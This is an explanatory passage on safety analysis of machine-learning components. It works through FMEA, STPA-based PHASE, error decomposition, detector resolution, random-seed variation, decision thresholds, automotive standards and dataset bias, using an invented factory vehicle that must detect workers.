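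Schmitt and colleagues divide development into eleven steps. In the first five, developers request, collect, ingest, validate and preprocess data. They then train, tune and analyze the model, deploy it, validate it and study the feedback from its use. For each step, Schmitt and colleagues describe possible failures and common remedies, and they provide a spreadsheet with these already filled in. The team rates how severe each failure is, how often it occurs and how likely they are to detect it. The product of the three ratings is the *risk priority number*, which determines what to fix first.

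The first five entries in the table below come from Schmitt and colleagues, and the rest are invented for the factory vehicle. One row concerns preprocessing.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | Preprocess data |
| Guide word | Missing |
| Failure mode | Insufficient data processing |
| Cause | Poor handling of missing values, which can introduce biases |
| Current control | Standard procedures for cleaning data |
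| Effect on the vehicle | The network misses crouching workers, and the vehicle may not brake |
| Severity | High, because the vehicle can break bones |
| Occurrence | Moderate, because annotators often skip half-hidden figures |
| Detection | Poor, because the same cleaning removed such figures from the test set |
| Recommended action | Check which poses and lighting conditions the cleaning removes |
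| Owner | The engineer responsible for the dataset |

In this invented case, annotators left some difficult figures unlabeled, and a cleaning script then deleted every frame with a missing label. Using a standard procedure did not prevent the flaw, because the script applied the same rule every time. It may even have removed the crouching workers more thoroughly than a careless person would have.

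The first five entries could apply to almost any product, including a film recommender. Only the effect column shows whether the failure matters for safety, and the team needs knowledge of the vehicle to complete it. If data scientists fill in the spreadsheet alone, they may well write only "lower accuracy" there.

Schmitt and colleagues give weak advice on model choice. They list incorrect algorithm selection as a possible failure during training and suggest optimizing the hyperparameters automatically to remedy it. Tuning finds better settings for the algorithm that developers have already chosen. If the chosen architecture cannot represent small, distant figures, a better learning rate will not fix that. Comparing several architectures would be a more suitable remedy, though an automatic search could include this comparison if the developers set it up that way.

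They recommend choosing hyperparameters by systematic search instead of trial and error, and using a separate validation set to check that the tuned model also works on other data. They cover data in much more detail. For example, slow collection can leave a model with images from the wrong season, and a test set derived from the training data can make a model look more reliable than it is.

Schmitt and colleagues warn that deploying a model inside a larger system can mask the model's failures. During a trial at the factory, the laser scanner might stop the vehicle every time the network missed somebody. With no collisions, the team could conclude that the network worked well. They recommend setting performance thresholds that the model must meet before deployment, which would require the team to measure the network's misses separately.

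The paper includes no completed project that uses the method. Schmitt and colleagues leave a proof of concept to future work and describe the method as one part of a wider safety case. For now, the spreadsheet is best understood as a collection of good practices whose effect on accidents or errors is unknown.

In an article in the Journal of System Safety's *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (2023), Glenn Carter and colleagues propose an FMEA that covers only the dataset. They are concerned that most checks count how often each attribute occurs in the data but ignore how much its absence would affect safety. A hundred images of forklifts and a hundred of crouching workers would score the same in such a count, though having too few images of crouching workers is far more dangerous.

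Carter and colleagues, who work on aviation and military systems, want teams to do the analysis before collecting data. The team starts from the hazards of the whole system and the requirements for the data, then asks what would happen if a given attribute were missing or wrong. It uses the answers to decide which images to collect first. Once the dataset exists, the team compares it with the analysis and deals with any gaps, perhaps with synthetic images or an extra safety requirement elsewhere in the system. Carter and colleagues say developers should report any remaining gap to the certification authority.

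Carter and colleagues use CV-HAZOP as an example. It is a catalogue of 1,469 entries in which computer-vision experts applied guide words to everything that can affect an image. An analyst would still have to add the effect on the learned model to each entry and, where data exist, a probability. That is a lot of work for one vehicle, although many entries would be irrelevant indoors. The Journal of System Safety article leaves model training for later papers, so it offers no help with architectures or hyperparameters. Carter and colleagues present the method as a proposal for discussion.

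Analysts typically use FMEA to study one failure at a time, so they can miss hazards that arise when several properties of a learned component combine. The factory might have enough images of crouching workers for the network to give them low but usable scores, and a decision threshold that works well for standing people. Each row of the FMEA spreadsheet could look acceptable, but the vehicle could still miss the crouching workers because their scores fall just below the threshold.

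### Unsafe decisions

STPA, Leveson's method, is better suited to such combinations because analysts start with the losses and the decisions that could lead to them. Rismani and colleagues drew on their experience with STPA to write PHASE, a guideline for machine-learning developers that uses the STPA steps described earlier.

For every decision or command in the control diagram, analysts ask whether it could lead to a hazard in any of four ways:

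- Somebody fails to take it.
- Somebody takes it when it is wrong to do so, or takes it incorrectly.
- Somebody takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It continues for too long or stops too soon.

The guideline applies these questions to a data filter in a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The filter removes unusual people from the training data as outliers. It could remove too many of them, or leave in so many that developers cannot build an accurate model. It could run before anyone has dealt with missing values, or keep deleting data for as long as the system is in use. In each case, the hazard is a low-quality training dataset.

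A filter for the factory's images could fail in the same ways. Crouching workers are rare, so a program that deletes unusual frames might delete the ones the network needs. An analyst could also find this flaw under "exclusion bias" on a checklist, but PHASE also requires the analyst to record who controls the filter and what feedback that person gets. If that person never sees the list of deleted frames, the missing feedback is a separate problem that correcting the dataset once will not solve.

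The sepsis project contains a rare published example of analysts judging which data flaws could cost a life and which could not. Rismani and colleagues linked each flaw in the training data to the losses it could contribute to:

| Flaw in the training data | Life or injury | Time | Reputation | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels are out of balance | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Labels are wrong | yes | yes | yes | yes |
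| Features exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The dataset is too small | no | yes | no | yes |

According to this table, a dataset that is too small wastes time and reduces quality but does not endanger the infants. Rismani and colleagues' summary gives no reason for that judgement, which is hard to reconcile with their analysis of the next stage. There they linked a model that misses its performance requirements to loss of life, and too little data is an obvious cause of such a model. They also write that a hazard within one boundary can lead to losses in another, so an analyst who traced the effects of the small dataset into the next stage would probably conclude that it does endanger the infants.

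In the second stage, Rismani and colleagues also found twelve unsafe control actions in model selection, hyperparameter optimization and the simulation of how the model would perform over time. Some arose because developers made decisions without asking doctors. In one scenario, a tuning routine favours overall accuracy over the trade-offs that matter in the clinic. The tuned model might then be poor at early detection, or work worse for some groups of patients.

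This complicates the advice from Schmitt and colleagues, who recommend automatic tuning as a protection against bad hyperparameters. A tuning routine finds settings that do well on the measure developers gave it. Most of the factory's frames probably show an empty floor or people standing in plain view, so a network can have excellent overall accuracy and still miss nearly everyone who crouches. Tuning for overall accuracy would not correct this problem and could make it worse, so somebody should check the measure before tuning starts.

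STPA can also reveal problems that no test of the model would show. Even if the hospital's early-warning model passes an accuracy test, a doctor could still misread its alarm or trust it too much.

The evidence for PHASE is somewhat better than for the other methods, but still limited. Rismani and colleagues checked the hazards from their three case studies against the literature and with experts. When they wrote up the cases, the sepsis model ran only in the background, without doctors using its results, and the insulin controller was still at the research stage, so neither case could show whether the predicted problems would occur in practice. They also taught an early version of PHASE in a graduate course and presented it in workshops. The feedback helped them improve the guideline, but it doesn't establish how many hazards a new user would overlook.

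One group of researchers compared STPA with FMEA on text-to-image systems and found STPA more structured and better at accounting for how a company organizes its development. This evidence is useful, though the same researchers went on to build their own method on STPA. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work that favours HAZOP because it is easier to carry out and explain. The two comparisons are compatible, because a thorough method can still be too laborious for a small team.

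Like the other methods, PHASE depends heavily on how analysts describe the system. Rismani and colleagues admit that analysts, who are free to choose which social and technical elements to include, can also leave some out, and they suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists. Even then, all of them might draw the system's boundary in the same place. If the factory bought its person detector from a supplier and the diagram showed only the factory, the analysts would miss any unsafe decision the supplier had made about the training images.

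## How can the choice of model and its settings cause harm?

A checklist or guide-word study may show a team that its network has an unsuitable architecture or an untuned learning rate, but the team still has to work out how that flaw could make the vehicle fail to detect a person. Statistical learning theory helps with the first part of this task by separating errors that come from the choice of model from errors that arise in training.

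### Two sources of error

Before training starts, developers choose a *family* of functions, such as all the functions that a network with ten layers of a certain width can compute. Training then picks one member of the family. In *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), von Luxburg and Schölkopf compare the trained model $f_n$ with the best member of the family, $f_{\mathcal{F}}$, and with the best function of any kind, $f_{Bayes}$. If $R(f)$ is the average loss of a function over the inputs it could meet, the trained model's excess error has two parts:

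$$R(f_n) - R(f_{Bayes}) = \underbrace{\big(R(f_n) - R(f_{\mathcal{F}})\big)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{\big(R(f_{\mathcal{F}}) - R(f_{Bayes})\big)}_{\text{approximation error}}$$

Suppose the factory's network gets 8 percent of images wrong. The best network in its family would get 3 percent wrong, and even the best possible detector would get 1 percent wrong, because crates hide some people completely. The approximation error is then 2 percentage points and the estimation error is 5 points, which is the most that better training could remove.

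Model mismatch mainly increases the approximation error, because no member of an unsuitable model family does the task well. Bad training settings and a shortage of images mainly increase the estimation error. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats these two causes separately, as *optimization error*, the gap that remains if training stops before it reaches the lowest possible loss on the training data, and *statistical error*, the effect of a limited sample.

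Some settings affect both approximation error and estimation error. A network's depth and width, for example, determine the family of functions it can compute. Enlarging that family never increases the approximation error, but *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) notes that the estimation error may grow because the best function becomes harder to find with limited data. This trade-off is a poor guide to the size of modern networks, though. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), it would suggest, but does not prove, that some architectures in practical use cannot learn at all. Having more parameters than training images is therefore not enough reason to reject a large network.

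Nobody can calculate the two errors exactly for a real factory, but experiments can suggest which is larger. If a larger network trained on the same images finds many more of the distant people, the original model family was probably too limited. If the same network improves with more images or longer training, the estimation error was probably the bigger problem.

The main weakness of this decomposition for safety is that $R$ is an average, so, like overall accuracy, it can hide rare but dangerous misses. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf's standard setting also assumes that training examples come from the same distribution as later inputs, so neither term covers dataset bias.

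### A network too coarse for distant people

Detectors usually shrink an image in several steps. After a 32-fold reduction, the network has a coarse grid with one cell for every block of 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose that the factory's network looks for people only in this grid. How much of a person is left depends on the camera's focal length $f$ in pixels, the person's height $H$ and the distance $Z$:

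$$h = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

With a focal length of 500 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall and 20 metres away is $500 \times 1.7 / 20 = 42.5$ pixels high in the image, little more than one cell.

| Distance | Height in the image | Cells after 32-fold reduction | Cells after 8-fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 425 pixels | 13.3 | 53.1 |
| 10 m | 85 pixels | 2.7 | 10.6 |
| 20 m | 42.5 pixels | 1.3 | 5.3 |
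| 50 m | 17 pixels | 0.5 | 2.1 |

One cell may be enough, because each cell holds many numbers, and these usually depend on pixels outside its own block as well. But designers of detectors for small objects treat having only one cell as a warning sign. *SDD-YOLO* (2026), which describes a system for spotting small drones from the ground, calls a single cell insufficient for locating a target reliably. The problem is also old. In *Pedestrian Detection* (2011), Dollár, Wojek and colleagues compared sixteen detectors on six datasets and found their performance disappointing for people who were partly hidden or appeared at low resolution.

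Whether the coarse grid can hurt anyone depends on how far away the vehicle must detect people. The factory vehicle brakes when a person is 2 metres away, and at that distance the person covers about 13 cells. If the network misses people at 20 metres but reliably finds them well before 2 metres, the mismatch is harmless at this speed. A car must detect people from much farther away. *Descriptor* (2026), a paper presenting a road-scene dataset, cites US regulations as requiring a car travelling at 100 km/h to detect pedestrians at least 50 metres away. With the factory's camera and network, a person at that distance would cover half a cell. Road cameras may have longer focal lengths, but small figures are still common. In the datasets that *Descriptor* examines, more than 35 percent of the labelled people are at most 29 pixels high.

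The same arithmetic can show that a different architecture would not fix the problem. A worker crouching to a height of 0.9 metres appears 225 pixels, or seven grid cells, high at a distance of 2 metres. If the network misses him there, the grid is an unlikely cause, and the team should first check how many crouching people the training images contain.

Where the grid is the cause, developers can make the network search a finer one as well. *SDD-YOLO* adds a grid with only a 4-fold reduction, so that an 8-pixel target covers two cells instead of one. *TriBand-BEV* (2026), a pedestrian detector that uses laser measurements, has a grid with only a 2-fold reduction and reports that this helps it find more of the pedestrians who cover few pixels. Some developers of detectors for aerial images also remove the 32-fold grid to save computing power. *ScopeMamba-YOLO* (2026) warns that the network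 then loses the wider view of the scene that helps it distinguish a small object from clutter. On a factory floor, such a network could confuse a distant worker with a stack of crates more often.

A team that compares only overall scores might not notice any of this. Five versions of *UniMamba* (2025), another detector based on laser measurements, used different reduction steps, and their overall detection scores ranged only from 67.9 to 68.5 out of 100. The choice of reduction step may matter little for that detector. But an overall score averages over many kinds of object and many distances, so it could also hide a larger loss among distant pedestrians. The factory's team would need to count misses by distance to find out.

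### Accurate but late

A finer grid has more cells, so the network needs more calculations for each image. The vehicle's computer may then take longer to produce an output while the vehicle keeps moving.

Suppose the factory vehicle travels at 1.5 metres per second. In the earlier example, it starts braking 2.0 metres from a person and needs 1.6 metres to stop on a dry floor or 1.9 metres on an oily one. If a larger network takes an extra 0.2 seconds, the vehicle moves another

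$$1.5 \text{ m/s} \times 0.2 \text{ s} = 0.3 \text{ m}$$

before it brakes. On the dry floor it still stops 0.1 metres short of the person. On the oily floor it would need 0.2 metres more than it has, so unless the laser scanner stops it, it hits the person even though the network detected him correctly. A car at 100 km/h would cover about 5.6 metres in the same 0.2 seconds.

An ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal this problem, because it compares each output with the correct label without measuring how long the output took. Developers may also run the test on an office computer much faster than the one in the vehicle. The team therefore has to measure the delay on the vehicle's own computer, preferably while the other programs are running, and include it in the braking calculation.

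Limited computing power means the team must choose between two kinds of mismatch. A small network may be unable to represent distant people, and a large one may be too slow. The small network is probably the better choice at the factory, where the vehicle only needs to detect people a few metres ahead. A fast road vehicle must detect distant people quickly, so its developers may have to buy a better computer or lower the vehicle's speed limit.

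### Learning rate and regularization

If the learning rate is too low, training may end long before the loss is as low as it could be. If it is too high, the training steps can jump back and forth across good solutions. Either mistake increases the optimization error, and the resulting network may fail to detect people whom the same architecture could have detected with a better learning rate.

Developers rarely have time to try every setting. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) treats this as minimizing the total error within a fixed training time by choosing the family of functions, the number of examples and the accuracy of the optimization. With one week of computing time, for example, the factory's team could train a large network briefly or a smaller one thoroughly. The team could not easily tell in advance which would miss fewer people.

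*Regularization* means discouraging a model from fitting accidental details of its training data. One common method adds a penalty for large parameters to the loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i;\theta),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The developer chooses $\lambda$. The network can overfit if $\lambda$ is too small, perhaps by memorizing the particular workers in the training images, and can become too simple to distinguish a worker from a pillar if $\lambda$ is too large. A moderately large value could also do the most harm in rare cases, because the network has limited flexibility and fitting those cases reduces its average loss only slightly.

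Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an example in which a bad setting does damage that no amount of data can repair. A *nearest-neighbour* classifier compares a new input with the training examples and takes a majority vote among the $k$ most similar ones, where $k$ is a hyperparameter. In their example, the label is "+1" in 90 percent of cases and "−1" in the other 10 percent, at random. The best possible rule always answers "+1" and is wrong 10 percent of the time. With $k = 1$, the classifier simply copies the label of the closest example, so it is wrong whenever exactly one of the two labels is "−1":

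$$2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$$

With $k = 1$, a nearest-neighbor classifier's error stays at about 18 percent however many examples the developer collects. With $k = 100$, the vote is almost always "+1" and the error falls nearly to 10 percent. Real detectors are far more complicated, but the example is a good reason to check the settings before paying for more photographs.

### Random seeds and underspecification

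Training also involves chance. A program typically sets the initial parameters at random and shuffles the examples. The *random seed* is the number that starts the random-number generator, so training runs with different seeds usually produce different networks. Ideally, the differences would not matter in practice.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed that the choice of model can matter a lot. They call a training process *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on ordinary test data. Such a process gives no basis for choosing among these models, even if some would work much better than others under new conditions.

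The simplest illustration from D'Amour and colleagues is a model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ describes how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is the number of days for which people are infectious. Early data therefore cannot distinguish $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 5$ from $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 10$, because both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day. But the standard equations predict that 23 percent of the population will be infected at the peak for the first pair and 40 percent for the second. (These numbers are only examples, and they found pairs whose peaks were orders of magnitude apart.) A program that fits this model will return one pair or another depending on its starting values.

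In a similar experiment with image classifiers, they trained 50 networks of a standard type, ResNet-50, on the image collection ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger network already trained on another collection, changing only the seed and the initial parameters of the last stage of training. All the networks classified ordinary images, images with artificial damage such as pixelation, and photographs from ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

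| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 networks had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary images also barely predicted its accuracy on damaged ones. Two ResNet-50 networks gave different answers for 16 percent of ordinary images and 51 percent of ObjectNet images.

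The artificial damage was at its highest level, and a safety engineer would reject a network with 20 percent accuracy whatever its seed. For the factory, the more relevant result is probably that brightness changes had only a small effect on the variation between seeds, while pixelation had a large one. The team would have to test the conditions in its own hall, such as dust and dim light, because stability in one may not carry over to another.

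D'Amour and colleagues also tested medical models intended for real use. They trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, differing only in the random initialization of the final training stage. The models' performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The comparison used only 287 images from that camera type, but a statistical test found that sampling noise was unlikely to explain the difference. In a similar experiment with ten skin-disease models, performance on one skin type varied in a way that was hard to attribute to chance, although the researchers call those results exploratory.

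Underspecification differs from a fault that the data cause in every model. If every worker in the training images wears an orange vest, as in the earlier example, every seed might produce a network that relies on vests. If the images instead let a network recognize people by either vests or body shape, one seed could produce a network that uses vests and another seed one that uses shape. Both networks would pass the ordinary test, but only the second would find a visitor without a vest.

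### Studies of seed variation since 2025

More recent work confirms that equally accurate models can differ greatly, though its results are less uniform. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to recognize handwritten digits and another ten to detect frost in images of Mars. They used a program that tries to prove that no small change to an image, up to a set limit per pixel, would alter the network's answer. A network's *certified robustness* is the share of 100 test images for which the program succeeds.

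The digit networks had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. But at one size of input change, their certified robustness averaged 54.3 percent with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The Mars networks varied less, by up to 11.8 points. Le and Cao compared these figures with the improvements in certified robustness claimed in eleven papers, and every one was smaller than 11.8 points.

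Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached a fixed accuracy, so the accuracies were bound to be close. Their program had five minutes to find a proof for each image, and failing to find one in that time doesn't establish that the network would make a mistake. For the digit networks, the variation was largest at the setting where about half the images passed, and smaller at neighbouring settings. The Mars figure of 11.8 points was the highest of six, and the other five were between 4.9 and 6.3. Le and Cao call the Mars task safety-critical, but a wrong answer about frost is unlikely to injure anyone. The experiment still shows that a team cannot use accuracy as a substitute for checking robustness on the particular network it intends to install.

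Le and Cao object to training many networks and keeping the most robust one, because this treats the seed as another hyperparameter and tunes it on the test results. When they split their 100 images into halves, a digit network that did well on one half nearly always did well on the other, but the relationship was much weaker for the Mars networks. The team could still choose the best of ten candidates, because the factory will install one particular network and not a whole training process. It would then need to test that network on new images that played no part in the choice.

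Some systems vary much less. *HERMES* (2026) trained six types of model to predict dangerous encounters between road users at junctions, using five seeds for each. The differences between runs were generally small, and the best model's advantage over two of its competitors was much larger than the variation between seeds. This is good evidence that the ranking was not an accident, but it does not by itself show that runs with different seeds would perform similarly under unusual conditions. The ResNet-50 networks also looked stable until D'Amour and colleagues changed the images.

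Even several seeds may provide too little evidence about rare accidents. *MOVER* (2026) describes a planning model for driverless cars. Its developers trained it with three seeds and tested each on 220 simulated routes. With one of the seeds, the car hit a pedestrian on one route. If the routes were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.01 to 2.5 percent. A developer who picked a seed because it had one pedestrian collision instead of two would mostly be responding to chance. In another test, the compared versions had between 18 and 31 collisions in 15,357 checks, and *MOVER* treats those differences as statistically unresolved.

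A reasonable check for the factory would be to train perhaps ten networks with different seeds and count each network's misses separately for crouching workers, dim light and other difficult conditions. Large differences between the networks would indicate that the training images and settings leave detection in those conditions partly to chance. The team could then use more suitable images or rely more on the laser scanner. Small differences would be reassuring only for the conditions tested, and even then only if the networks miss few workers, since all ten could consistently miss those who are crouching.

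### Choosing the decision threshold

Even a well-trained network can be dangerous if the decision threshold is so high that the vehicle does not act on the network's warnings. Developers can change the threshold without retraining the network, and they often set it to 0.5. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf show that this is the best threshold if all mistakes are equally harmful, but a missed hazard can injure a worker, while a false alarm may only delay a delivery.

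Suppose the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that they match real frequencies, so that 3 percent of all objects with a score of 0.03 are people. Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. For an object with score $p$, stopping has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ and driving on has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. Stopping is at least as cheap when

$$p\,c_{FN} \geq (1-p)\,c_{FP} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \geq \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

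If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false stop, the threshold for stopping is $1/(1+99) = 0.01$. Counting the harm of a false stop as 1, the expected harm for an object with a score of 0.03 is 0.97 if the vehicle stops and 2.97 if it drives on. A vehicle with a threshold of 0.5 would drive on, and it would do the same for an object with a 40 percent chance of being a person.

The losses from errors depend on the rest of the system. If the laser scanner stopped the vehicle after nine out of ten misses, the average loss from a miss would fall from 99 to 9.9, ignoring the loss from those stops. The threshold that minimizes average loss would rise to about 0.09. If somebody later removed the scanner, that threshold would be much too high, even though the network had not changed.

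False alarms can also injure people. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) examines a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car. A car that brakes for a nonexistent sign may be hit from behind, so the paper sets separate safety requirements for missed signs and false detections. The cost $c_{FP}$ should include such accidents, and very frequent false stops could tempt workers to bypass the system.

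The formula works only if the scores stay calibrated in operation. D'Amour and colleagues compared two of their eye-disease networks that differed only in their seeds. The networks were almost equally well calibrated on the four camera types in the training data, but their calibration differed considerably on the new type. A threshold of 0.01 could therefore be low enough for one network and too high for the other. The threshold with the lowest expected cost also may not be safe. A factory that assigned a low price to an injury would get a high threshold from the same formula, and even at 0.01 the vehicle drives on when a real worker gets a score of 0.005. The team still has to compare the resulting miss rate with the risk it can tolerate.

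### What Salay and Czarnecki proposed

The car safety standard ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can reduce dangerous software faults to an acceptable level by developing software rigorously enough. It requires more rigour for riskier functions. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) examined which of the standard's software development requirements make sense for learned components.

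Salay and Czarnecki found two main obstacles. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, and engineers cannot read a neural network the way they read ordinary code. By their weighted count, about half of the standard's verification and testing methods become unusable without a specification. If a specification exists but nobody can interpret the model, about three quarters of the verification methods become unusable, while nearly all the testing methods remain usable.

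To fill the gaps, they proposed new requirements. One asks developers to analyze whether the training procedure is adequate in four respects, which look like this at the factory:

- **Differences between training and operation.** The camera may sit at a different angle on the vehicle than it did when the team took the training images.
- **Change over time.** The factory may rearrange its shelves, so that the images gradually become out of date.
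- **Safety in the loss function.** The loss may count a missed person no more heavily than an unnecessary stop.
- **Regularization.** The network may overfit to the people and places in the training images.

Salay and Czarnecki wanted developers to use the most interpretable type of model that can do the task. Developers who chose a less interpretable one would have to justify it in the *safety case*, the documented argument that the system is safe. Teams would therefore have to consider approximation error, because an interpretable model is no help if it is too simple to represent a person. Salay and Czarnecki also preferred models with relevant knowledge built in. A *convolutional* network, for instance, applies the same calculations at every position in the image, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a worker looks like on the left and on the right.

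They require developers to validate the trained model and use the results to choose suitable hyperparameters. They mention only overfitting as an effect of bad settings, which is too narrow, since a very low learning rate or excessive regularization can also make a network miss people. Their four points for the training procedure don't include random seeds, so a team could satisfy that requirement with a single training run and never discover that another seed gives very different results in dim light.

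Their proposals for testing are stricter. They kept the standard's demand for resource tests, which could reveal a network that is too slow for the vehicle's computer. They also concluded that, under ISO 26262, developers must carefully assess every failure on the test set, and added a requirement to check that the model passes or fails for the right reasons. For the person detector of Kurzidem and colleagues, described earlier, that would have meant assessing 1,897 missed people. A team could sort the misses into groups, such as hidden or distant people. This would still be a lot of work, but probably some of the most useful in the project, because a list of misses sorted by cause gives the team much more guidance than an average error rate.

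### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks

Salay and Czarnecki's requirements were only a proposal, but the car industry now has a specification for AI, ISO/PAS 8800. Hawkins's stop-sign example shows how developers might apply it. Developers must justify their claim that the AI technologies and methods they chose can fulfil the safety requirements. They must also define sufficient design or development measures and argue that they work. If the AI system meets its requirements for only some inputs, developers must report this to the people responsible for the rest of the vehicle.

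The requirement closest to the problem of late outputs is that developers identify differences between the computers and software they use for development and those in the vehicle. They must then evaluate how these differences could affect safety and take further measures if necessary. At the factory, this would cover a network that is fast enough only on the office computer.

In Hawkins's example, the developers choose YOLO, a widely used type of detector, and start from a network that had worked in a self-driving truck. They record their choices of model and training method in a development log, along with their reasons and the improvements they observed. They train many candidates and keep those that meet the requirements for performance and robustness. From these they choose one with the best trade-off between false positives and false negatives, considering how each kind of mistake would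 affect the vehicle. People who did not help develop the model then create the data for the final verification.

This procedure addresses several of the problems described above. Training many candidates lets developers notice variation between runs, and the separate verification data help them avoid choosing a model that did well by luck. But the published reasons for using YOLO are rather weak. Hawkins mentions its success in other driving applications and also its known difficulty with varied surroundings, which the developers try to reduce with special training techniques. Success in a truck does not establish that the network can recognize a small sign at the required 80 metres. With the factory's 500-pixel camera, a sign 0.75 metres high would be less than 5 pixels high at that distance. A road vehicle would presumably have a better camera, but a good justification should include this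 calculation for the actual camera and network.

The example's performance measure also does not specify a decision threshold. Hawkins requires a *mean average precision* of at least 0.90, a score that combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are correct and how accurately it locates them. This score summarizes performance over many possible thresholds, but the car operates with one, so a model could reach 0.90 and still miss too many signs at the threshold its developers selected. Hawkins does ask developers to demonstrate that the score satisfies the original safety requirements, one of which is to detect stop signs correctly in 95 percent of frames within 80 metres. To demonstrate this convincingly, they would have to measure the misses at the threshold and delay the car will have on the road.

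## How can a biased dataset cause harm?

Even a suitable network with well-chosen settings can miss people, because training only reduces errors on the images the team collected. If those images differ systematically from what the vehicle's camera will film, the network can perform well on them but poorly on the factory floor. Whether analysts call such a bias a hazard or a cause of one, they have to trace how it leads the vehicle to fail to detect someone.

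### From biased images to a missed person

The four types of data bias in *Challenges of Machine Learning Applied to Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* lead to wrong outputs by different routes.

*Sample bias* leaves a gap in the training data. If the training images show no crouching workers, they don't determine how the network will classify one. The output depends instead on the assumptions built into the chosen family of models. The network might recognise the worker by his head and arms, or mistake his low, round shape for a sack.

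*Measurement bias*, in that paper's sense, could occur if the team took every picture with one good hand-held camera, while the vehicle's cheaper camera produces grainy images in dim aisles. A network that relies on sharp outlines would then give people in those aisles low scores. But using a single camera does little harm if the vehicle will use the same one, mounted at the same height. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026) uses the term for nearly the opposite problem, in which hospitals record or prepare their data inconsistently. Both problems depend on whether the training data resemble the data in operation.

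*Confirmation bias* lets the network learn a shortcut, such as detecting vests instead of people. It then gives a low score to a visitor without a vest and may give a high score to a vest on a coat hook. Artificial images can cause the same problem if the program that generates them always uses the same background colour.

*Exclusion bias* has the same effect on the network as sample bias, but it is easier to overlook because the team remembers taking the pictures that were later excluded from the dataset.

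Labelling errors can be worse than missing images, because they train the network to give the wrong answer. Suppose annotators label only 40 percent of half-hidden people and leave the rest as background. With a common type of loss, the average loss for such figures at a score of $p$ is

$$-0.4\log p - 0.6\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.4$. A perfectly trained network would therefore give these people a score of 0.4, and a vehicle with a decision threshold of 0.5 would drive on. If the same annotators labelled the test images, the test would even count some correct detections as false positives. Occasional random slips do much less damage, since they lower the best score only slightly.

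Annotators can also mark the wrong area. Suppose they habitually leave out the feet, so the network's boxes are 10 percent too short. If the software calculates distance from box height, it will overestimate every distance by about 11 percent. A vehicle that should brake at 2.0 metres would then brake at 1.8 metres. That is enough on the dry floor in the earlier example, where it needs 1.6 metres to stop, but too late on the oily floor, where it needs 1.9 metres.

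### Four properties of a good dataset

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, turn the question round and list the properties that a dataset for a safety-critical system should have:

- **Relevant.** The data match the intended use. Pictures of German road signs are not relevant to a car for British roads.
- **Complete.** The data cover the conditions of use and suitable combinations of features. Animal photographs in which the background goes with the species fail this test, and so do factory images in which only people in vests appear.
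- **Balanced.** No class or feature is badly outnumbered within the dataset. A product for people of all ages has unbalanced data if nearly all of it comes from people between 20 and 40, as often happens with volunteers.
- **Accurate.** Sensors and labels reflect reality. This is sometimes hard even to define, since annotators may disagree on whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

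Balance and completeness are easy to confuse. Anyone can check balance by counting the images, but checking completeness requires knowledge of the factory. A dataset with equal numbers of standing and crouching workers is balanced in that respect, but it is incomplete if maintenance staff use ladders every week and no image shows a person on one. A complete dataset also covers faults. Ashmore and colleagues count a fly on the camera lens as part of the normal surroundings and a cracked lens as a system failure, and they want the data to cover both.

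A dataset can also lose its relevance through *leakage*, in which the training data contain information that will not be available in operation. For example, if a hospital's patient numbers are distinctive for people who already have the diagnosis, a model could learn to predict the diagnosis from the number instead of the scan.

The list is a good set of questions, but it doesn't specify how much of each property is enough. Ashmore and colleagues write that detecting an imbalance in a feature is straightforward, but predicting its effect on the model and correcting for it are both open problems. The factory's team can easily find out that 1 percent of its images show visitors, but it can only learn whether that is too few by measuring how often the model misses them.

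### Conditions that are rare and conditions that are absent

Suppose 30 percent of the vehicle's encounters with people happen in dim light. A dataset with 5 percent dim images underrepresents dim light, and a dataset with none omits it entirely.

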